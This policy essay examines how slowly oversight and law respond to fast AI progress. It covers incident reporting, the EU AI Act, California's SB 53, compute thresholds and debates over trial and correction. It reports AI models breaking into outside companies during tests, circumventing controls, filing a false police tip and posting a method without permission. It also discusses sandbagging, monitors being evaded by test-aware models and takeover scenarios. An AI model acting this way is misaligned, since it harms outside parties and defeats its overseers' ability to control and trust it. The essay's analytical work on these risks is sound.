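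In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew about the attack before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. Under the EU code, the five days for reporting would have started only when OpenAI realised its own models were involved.

The California law also covers few incidents. It requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported any deaths or injuries, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four break-ins. Its incidents therefore seem to fall outside the law, and it disclosed them voluntarily. It is less clear whether OpenAI's incident would count, since its models circumvented controls but may not have deceived anyone. Reports made to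 California are exempt from public-records requests, so other developers may not learn from them in time.

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also gives a careless developer a reason not to look for incidents. Running it from the incident would be unfair, because a developer could break the law before it could have known about the incident. The EU code partly solves this by asking developers to look for incidents in outside sources, such as media and police reports, and to make it easy for others to report them. But Anthropic's cases were in its own transcripts, and the organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

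A more useful rule would limit how long a developer may leave records of risky tests unreviewed. If Anthropic had needed to check every run with live internet access within a week, it could have found the false tip by 25 July. The work seems manageable for a large company, since Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in less than six weeks. Deciding what reviewers must look for would be harder, because a search for break-ins can miss an invented police tip.

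### Evidence that the loop is fast

Once these companies knew about an incident, they mostly moved faster than fisheries managers do. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of trouble and told the public a week later. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some model training and moved teams to security work until they met set criteria. On 9 October, Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

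OpenAI's disclosure also shortened Anthropic's detection lag. Without it, Anthropic might have taken much longer to discover its own three break-ins. Anthropic's report then urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger thezvi calls the days without human monitoring a colossal failure but gives OpenAI some credit for disclosing the incident quickly once it knew.

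However, the fastest changes covered only the kind of test that had just failed. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, but it did not announce an end to live internet access in other internal tests until 78 days later, after finding the false tip and several milder cases. Changing how the models behave has been slower still. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the improvement, but it could not find a single root cause, and models may behave differently outside a simulation.

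### Incidents that nobody finds or publishes

AI companies decide what to search for and, mostly, what to publish. Google's Gemini got into three real companies' websites during a test in May, and Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to reporting by The Verge summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The disclosure came about four months after the test. If Google knew in May, an early announcement could have prompted other developers to check their tests two months before OpenAI's announcement did.

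The average measured delay is also likely to be too short, because nobody can measure the delay for an incident that is still undiscovered. Suppose companies find half of their incidents after one month and the other half after twelve. Someone who checks six months after the incidents will know only about the first half and will calculate an average delay of one month, when the true average is six and a half. The January incident, the last of the four break-ins in Anthropic's record to be discovered, had the longest delay and so raised the average.

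Public databases can completely hide the delay between an incident and its disclosure. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, carries the date of OpenAI's disclosure, not the breach. Counting incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden cluster from July to October 2026, although the events go back to January. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed six more reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. Some of the apparent increase must come from companies searching harder for incidents.

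Dividing the number of incidents by the number of runs searched, as with catch per unit of effort, would correct for this. Anthropic's July report makes this possible because it gives both numbers, and 6 of 141,006 runs led to break-ins. Its October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts searched, so outsiders can't tell how common such behaviour is. The UK institute found a far higher rate, 9 of 43 runs, but it was testing a single model and had deliberately switched on internet access.

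Outside investigators can check some of this. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allowed its staff to share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, and asked METR and the research group Redwood Research to assess its models' behaviour. These arrangements are better than self-reporting alone, and preparations for METR's investigation uncovered the January incident before the investigation began. But both companies invited their investigators after an incident had become public, and a company that has found or published nothing has no such investigation to prepare for.

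## How long AI rules take to write and apply

A company can change its own practice within a day, as Anthropic did when it stopped its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. A rule that binds every company usually needs legislation, and most AI legislation so far has taken years.

| Rule | Clock starts | Rule applies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk uses of AI | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 at the earliest | 6 years 7 months |
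| EU duties for general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| California's SB 53 | Earlier bill, February 2024 | January 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Scandal, about January 2026 | December 2026 | About 11 months |
| EU postponement of the high-risk duties | Proposal, November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |

For comparison, Canada closed the northern cod fishery three and a half years after the first official warning. The comparison is rough because most of the timelines for AI rules start when someone proposed a law, and people still disagree about when the first reliable warning about AI came.

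### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, policing and border control. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, because a developer builds one model and other people find thousands of uses for it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when negotiations over the Act were well under way. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU "scrambled to modify" the Act to cover general-purpose models.

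The Act entered into force in August 2024, and developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The developers' duties began 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and enforcement began 44 months after it. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the best models' time horizon grows about 30-fold in 32 months.

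The high-risk duties are taking longer still. Most were due to start in August 2026, but European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to show compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment was published on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline, and came into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

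The postponement was defensible because companies would have struggled to meet duties that nobody had yet spelled out. But the EU itself had set the timetable for the standards, and people screened by AI for jobs or at borders will wait another 16 months for the Act's protections. The change leaves the duties of general-purpose model developers in place.

### California and Congress

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first major AI safety bill, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations.

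Wiener started again with SB 53 on 7 January 2025. At first, the bill dealt mainly with protecting whistleblowers and building a public computing cluster. In July, Wiener drew on the experts' report to add duties for the largest developers to disclose their safety practices, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The disclosure duties went from amendment to signature in 12 weeks, though legislators had by then been arguing about the subject for a year and a half.

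SB 53 passed partly because it required less than SB 1047. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law sets no particular standard, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, and that Wiener considers this a mistake. California is now moving back towards stronger rules, and on 18 November 2026 it published its next steps on mandatory safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The compromise produced a law sooner than another fight over SB 1047 probably would have, but more than two years after that bill was vetoed, the mandatory standards are not yet in place.

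According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the debate in Washington shifted in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual hacking abilities. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July, they introduced the draft's safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject.

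*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. On 4 December there was no law regulating the most advanced models, but there were three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

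Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would apply from July 2028, about 27 months after the Mythos announcement. During those 18 months, the best models' time horizon would grow about sevenfold at METR's long-run rate and about 70-fold at its recent rate.

Some of that wait is probably unavoidable, because a new regulator has to write standards and hire evaluators before it can apply those standards. The draft sensibly gives the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once. Congress could also bring forward the duties that need no new staff, such as publishing a safety framework, which California already requires of the largest developers.

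The White House can move faster than Congress. In early December, a White House body called the SI Force gave developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues also describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. But any president can revoke an executive order. Joe Biden's order on AI, issued in October 2023, lasted until Donald Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025.

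### Why the nudification ban was quick

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the EU's ban to the worldwide outrage that followed. In March, members of the European Parliament wrote the ban into their version of the Digital Omnibus, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. They reached a deal with the member states' governments on 7 May, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

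The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reports that the ban applies to companies that market an AI system for making "nudified" images, or that market an AI system without reasonable measures to prevent them. It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

The timing of the Omnibus probably did the most to speed up the ban. The Commission had proposed the amendment before the scandal, and legislators who wanted to postpone the high-risk duties had to finish it before 2 August. Members of Parliament could therefore attach the ban to a bill that already had a deadline. A separate law would have needed its own Commission proposal and time on the legislative schedule.

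The ban was also easy to write. Legislators added it to Article 5, the AI Act's existing list of forbidden practices, so they did not have to create a regulator or wait for technical standards. Anyone can recognise the harm from the image, and few politicians would want to defend the apps in public. Agreement still took some work. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, said Parliament had "fought for the ban", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

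Eleven months understates the delay, however, because it counts from the scandal. An app called DeepNude was producing fake nude pictures of women in 2019. Measured from then, the EU's response took more than seven years. The EU acted quickly only after the harm had spread through one of the world's largest social networks.

### How a compute threshold goes out of date

A rule can also take effect on time but after the technology has changed. SB 53 covers "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Legislators like this measure, called training compute, because developers can calculate it before release and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The threshold comes from Biden's order of October 2023, so it was almost two years old when Newsom signed SB 53.

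In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less. The models below 10^26 included some that had advanced the frontier, meaning that they could do things no earlier model could. A model can therefore be among the best in the world without being a frontier model under California law.

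Developers often quote only the compute for the first stage of training, but the statute and Anthropic's figure both include later stages, so the difference is not one of bookkeeping. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that the statute counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, says that Anthropic's figure includes those later stages too, citing a clarification from the company.

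Anthropic very likely remains covered. A reply to that post points out that "most" means the largest models, such as Mythos, could still be above the line. One such model is enough, because the law's main duties fall on companies. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and the strictest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as the National Law Review explains. Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework. But the law requires transparency reports only for new frontier models and incident reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic could release a highly capable model below the line without either requirement applying to it.

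A company that keeps all its models below the line would escape these duties entirely. This gets easier every year, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. An ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would three years later take

10^26 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24,

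or about 4 percent of the legal threshold. To keep catching models with that ability, California would have to lower its line by the same factor.

When SB 53 passed, the more common worry was that its computing threshold would come to cover too many models. Orrick expected cheaper computing and heavy investment to push more and more models over it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

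Spending on training can push hundreds of unremarkable models over a fixed compute threshold while better methods keep a few excellent ones under it. Raising the threshold would catch fewer of the unremarkable models but miss more of the excellent ones, so no single number can solve both problems. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had already argued that regulators should use compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and should update the threshold and add other measures. Kaplan's figures strengthen that case. A regulator could set the threshold low, require little of the developers who cross it, and use test results to decide which models need strict safeguards.

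Another single measure might not work better. Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have published their companies' trends in pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects improvements in training methods as well as increases in compute. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a law based on pretraining loss would miss much of what makes a model dangerous.

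### Who can move the line

Californian officials have twice come close to getting the power to change these definitions. The version of SB 1047 that legislators passed in 2024 would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model by regulation, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the California Legislature's summary, but Newsom vetoed it. In the summer of 2025, a version of SB 53 allowed the Attorney General to redefine which developers counted as large, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but legislators removed that power before passing the bill. The final law only requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The definitions stay in the statute, according to a California Legislature analysis.

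The department can therefore respond to Kaplan's figures within weeks, but it can't act on them. If legislators passed a new definition in 2027 on their normal schedule, it would take effect on 1 January 2028, 13 months after Kaplan published. An urgency bill would take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds majority.

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a rule it writes under powers given by the AI Act. The Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, or six if they extend the period. The Commission can also apply the strictest duties to an individual model below the threshold. A Claude model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would be above the threshold anyway, but the Commission could use this second power to apply the same duties to an equally capable model that took a tenth as many.

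### Whether law is always too slow

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance organisation Fathom, said in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He was praising the FRONTIER Act, and wants a market of independent verifiers instead of fixed, detailed rules. The California threshold supports part of this complaint, because a number in a statute starts to go out of date before the governor signs it. But legislators do not have to write numbers into statutes, and several kinds of rule can change without a new statute.

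One is a general duty. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies. Such a duty typically requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and what is foreseeable changes with events. In June 2026, a developer might have argued that nobody could expect a model under test to break into another company. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, that argument would have been hopeless, even with no change to the wording of the law. However, courts usually decide what was reasonable after the harm, often years later, and until then companies have to guess.

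Codes of practice are more specific. The EU's code for general-purpose models turns the Act's broad duties into steps developers can follow, and officials can revise it without reopening the Act. Experts and companies took more than nine months to write the first version, from September 2024 to July 2025, and finished about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. That is much faster than the Act, but slow compared with a time horizon that doubles every three months.

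SB 53 goes further by requiring each large developer to write its own safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These duties can keep pace with a company's work, but they can also let it relax its rules as quickly as it tightens them. The public then has to rely on the published reasons and on whoever checks them.

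Delay has sometimes improved the rules, too. If the EU had passed the Commission's 2021 draft within a year, the AI Act would have had no duties designed for general-purpose models. In the United States, Bullock judged the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act to be the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state laws. Five months later, none of the three bills before Congress overrides stronger state laws, so by Bullock's reasoning it was better that Congress did not pass the June draft.

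This defence of delay has limits, because the EU could have passed a narrower Act in 2022 and added general-purpose models later. The Omnibus showed that it can amend the Act in eight months. Waiting also doesn't produce evidence by itself. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma: acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while acting late can leave people exposed to serious risks. It proposes passing laws like SB 53 first, because they make companies disclose the information legislators will need to write later rules. That seems better than waiting or guessing, provided legislators then use the information.

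### Evidence and staff

Giving the job to an agency lets rules change faster, but officials still have to know what to change them to. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) recounts a discussion of Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. The Index found that developers report regularly on their models' capabilities but only inconsistently on safety and related qualities. Elham Tabassi, a measurement specialist at the Brookings Institution, added that engineers designed most evaluation methods for physical things that behave predictably, whereas errors can compound when AI models pass work to one another.

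Kaplan's disclosure illustrates the difficulty. According to Kaplan, public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have usually been too high, but this better evidence came from a company that chose to publish it. A Californian official with full power to move the threshold in 2026 would probably have relied on the public estimates, and might have concluded that the threshold was working or even needed to go up.

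Agencies also need people who can judge such evidence, and the companies employ many of them. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, so the evaluators would need to work at the companies' speed. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would instead rely on independent organisations, which would need to hire the same kind of people. Outside testers were already complaining in July that they had only days with new models, and now every frontier developer has to find an auditor by 31 December. A firm could meet that deadline by hiring an auditor who doesn't have time to do a thorough job.

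Legislators could require developers to report how much compute they used for every model they release, including those below the threshold. Developers already know these figures, so collecting them would take almost no effort. The Department of Technology could then use them in its yearly recommendations and notice capable models that fall below the threshold without waiting for a company to mention them.

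## Whether AI can still be governed by trial and correction

The best models' time horizon recently doubled in about three months, and it has often taken longer than that to build a hard test, find an incident or pass a law. Some people who accept this think AI improves in small enough steps for late corrections to work. Others think one of the coming failures will leave nobody able to correct it.

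### Learning from use

The best-known argument for trial and correction is in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can, to arrive in a sudden jump. Developers who expect a jump can only practice for it, so OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, a language model that was weak by later standards. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Under this approach, which it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases models in steps, studies how people use and misuse them, and gives society time to adapt.

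OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also expects that some future models may be too risky for general release. It might limit those models to trusted users or release only their outputs.

Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought the post inclined the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The post does not state that standard, but it leaves the release criteria to a separate document, so a reader can't tell from the post how much evidence would stop a release.

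OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where trial and correction worked. During a staff trial, a model built to work alone for long periods got around restrictions in ways that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI cut off access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer and built a monitor that follows a sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

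This is good evidence that a developer can learn from failures quickly, although OpenAI chose the tasks and judged the results itself. But OpenAI did not apply the lesson widely. It published this account on 20 July 2026, and the next day it disclosed that models under test had broken into Hugging Face. The new monitor covered staff use of one model, while the company had switched off its usual safeguards for the tests that led to the break-in.

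Stopping a failure also does not always undo it. The long-running model posted a new training method on a public website without permission. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already used the method in their own work. Although nobody was hurt, OpenAI could not make the method secret again.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think trial and correction will fail once an AI could overpower humanity. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can make and correct many mistakes before that point, but the first AI beyond it must already be safe. If it weren't, nobody would survive to correct the mistake. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch. They also doubt that lessons from weak systems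 will carry over, since an AI that could escape human control has options that a weaker one never had.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky that developers have to succeed on the first critical try, but denied that they can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. In the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he had argued that growth would probably be fast but continuous. Someone would probably build a slightly less capable AI before anyone built an extremely capable one, and the earlier AI would already be changing the world. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. People would then see powerful AI coming and have somewhat weaker systems to study.

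Continuous growth can still be too fast for a slow process of trial and correction. A quantity that doubles every three months grows smoothly, but it is 16 times as large after a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that by November 2026 Christiano thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Warnings can therefore come first, as Christiano predicted, and still leave less time than most AI laws have taken.

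### Slow adoption and late control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think most people in this debate track the wrong quantity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. They argue that harm and benefit mostly follow adoption, which takes decades because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the lag formula should use the doubling time of AI adoption, and the existing loops may be fast enough.

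A test score does not measure harm, partly because hospitals and banks will not hand over important decisions on the day a better model comes out. But the break-ins of 2026 happened during AI companies' own tests, before any customer had adopted the models involved. AI companies are also the quickest to adopt AI, and they use it to build more AI, so slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection against risks that arise inside these companies.

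Slow adoption can also make correction harder. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new but do not yet know what harm it will do, and that by the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. The first International AI Safety Report (2025) describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden leap in capabilities.

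The two dilemmas call for somewhat different remedies. Better measurement eases the evidence dilemma by providing evidence sooner. It helps less with Collingridge's dilemma, since some effects only appear once many people use a technology. Collingridge recommended choosing options that are easy to reverse. For AI, this favours running a model on the developer's own computers, where the developer can switch it off, over publishing its weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody can recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them.

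### Failures that end the learning

Whether people can recover from a failure matters more than how long the correction takes. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of models has a 5 percent chance of a serious failure. If people can recover from every failure, they should still expect some damage over ten generations, and slow correction makes it worse because each fault lasts longer. They also learn from each failure, so the chance of another should fall.

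If each of ten generations has a 5 percent chance of an unrecoverable failure, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Correcting faults twice as fast after they appear would not change that figure, because this failure could not be corrected. Developers can only lower the 5 percent beforehand, using theory or evidence from smaller failures. The argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore depends heavily on whether small failures resemble the unrecoverable one.

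In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a group of AI agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this might be possible within 6 to 12 months of his September essay. He compares trying to make AI safe in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but thinks that studying current models can help prevent such a disaster.

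There is some evidence that trial and correction can still work for AI. OpenAI found that when it improved a long-running model's results on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in actual use. In a recreation of an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 had, but their behavior was still far from safe.

But developers have mostly learned from failures that the models did not hide. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, warn that a misaligned model could deliberately do badly on a test so that its developer would take fewer precautions. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four break-ins, which is reassuring about those models but means the break-ins taught Anthropic little about catching a model that does conceal what it is doing.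 Barnett and Thiergart work at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, but their warning does not depend on the institute's wider view that disaster is likely.

Small failures are clearly worth studying, despite Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts. But nobody has shown that fixing these failures will be enough for a system that can outwit its testers.

### How long the loops have

Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, leave very little time for trial and correction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even the forecaster who expected this soonest gave it only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. By 10 November, all of them thought it would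 probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They calculated from this that AI was making progress about 1.7 times (2^0.8) as fast as it would have been without AI. That put this measure five months ahead of AI 2027, their scenario of rapid progress. But the 1.7 figure is rough, because METR's uncertainty range for the overall speed-up implies an AI contribution of anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 times.

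Outsiders can't check that number well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment also covers only one company, and Google DeepMind reported different findings about itself.

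The forecasters' record suggests they tend to expect things too soon. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. Data up to July raised the figure to about 75 percent. If they are wrong by the same proportion again, something they expect in a year will take 16 to 18 months, which is a real difference but doesn't give legislators much more time.

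Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a much longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. This is a broader milestone than a superhuman AI researcher, so part of the gap between the two forecasts comes from the different milestones. California took almost two years to get from its first major AI safety bill to a law in force. At that pace, legislators could not complete the process once by the AI Futures Project's date, but by Erdil's they could repeat it six times, learning from each law before writing the next.

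Recent data suggest faster growth than Erdil's median does. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. But faster progress on tests does not establish that AI will soon replace all researchers. Erdil himself gave about a 20 percent chance that AI improving AI would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. That chance is high enough for governments to prepare before the question is settled, if the failure might be unrecoverable.

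### Speeding up the loop

Under the lag formula, governments and developers can keep a danger smaller by shortening the total lag, acting while the danger is still small, or lengthening its doubling time. Halving the lag has the same effect as doubling the doubling time.

One way to shorten the lag is to have outside evaluators work inside the companies that build AI. Amodei proposed that every leading developer give such evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to doing so. The evaluators would examine how companies train models as well as the finished models, so they could notice a problem before a release. The precedent is bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee.

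Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how a company divides its computing power. These figures would help outsiders notice an acceleration sooner, provided someone independent can check them.

Access takes time even when everyone cooperates. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's analysis drew on internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. At the recent rate, the best models' time horizon would grow by about 80 percent in that period. Permanent evaluators would not have to start from nothing each time, but they would see more commercial secrets, and companies would want to redact more of what the evaluators publish.

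Developers can also use AI to speed up testing and oversight. OpenAI has found that AI-written criticism helps people notice flaws in a model's work, and it hopes more intelligent models will help to align even more intelligent ones. The idea is attractive because oversight would improve along with the models, but OpenAI acknowledges that nobody has proved it will work.

However, AI also speeds up the growth of capabilities, and it can't speed up every part of the loop. In a hypothetical case, the lag is 12 months, with 4 months of technical work and 8 months of human deliberation, and the danger doubles every 6 months. The danger then grows 4-fold before a measure takes effect. If AI makes technical work twice as fast, both in testing and in building new models, the danger doubles every 3 months. The lag falls only to 10 months because deliberation still takes 8, so the danger grows 10-fold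 before a measure takes effect.

AI monitors may also become less reliable as models improve. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for new shared safety measures. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting today's main methods of auditing alignment to degrade further as models become more aware that they are being tested. Running a monitor every minute helps little if the model has learned to pass its checks. Oversight by AI is still worth building because people can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts, but it is a poor reason to let capabilities grow faster.

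### Acting at an earlier trigger

An earlier trigger leaves the lag in place but starts the response sooner. AI companies did something like this in 2025. Bengio and colleagues describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because of concern about biological and other weapons. The companies acted when they could neither prove that their models were dangerous nor rule it out, which is the opposite of the standard that Brundage feared.

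The drawback is that people will sometimes lose useful abilities, or wait for them, when there was no danger. Fisheries managers face the same trade-off, since most stocks whose productivity fell abruptly did not later collapse. A false alarm does fairly little harm if it only leads to extra safeguards on a released model. It would do much more if it led to a year-long halt in development, and a few false alarms of that kind might lead companies and governments to ignore the next one.

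A trigger also needs a warning sign to set it off. Developers usually look for a precursor, an easier ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that this works only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor, testers can get the model to show the precursor, and the gap between the two abilities is large enough to act in. Nobody can currently predict the size of that gap, and both abilities might even appear together if a single improvement in training caused both. Something like this happened when OpenAI's models went from no successes to a perfect score on the UK's hardest hacking range.

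Testers can also miss a precursor that is already there. In tests that Barnett and Thiergart describe, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers later gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. A trigger set at, say, 20 percent would not have gone off in the first test, although the model could already exploit far more.

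Barnett and Thiergart would make developers list the assumptions behind their safety tests, justify them to outside experts, and stop development if the experts found the justification inadequate. This is sensible because it exposes weak reasoning before a failure occurs. But they also argue that nobody can yet justify several of these assumptions for AI that acts on its own. Applied strictly, their rule would therefore pause the most advanced work now, rather than serve as an earlier trigger for stopping it.

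### Slowing the growth

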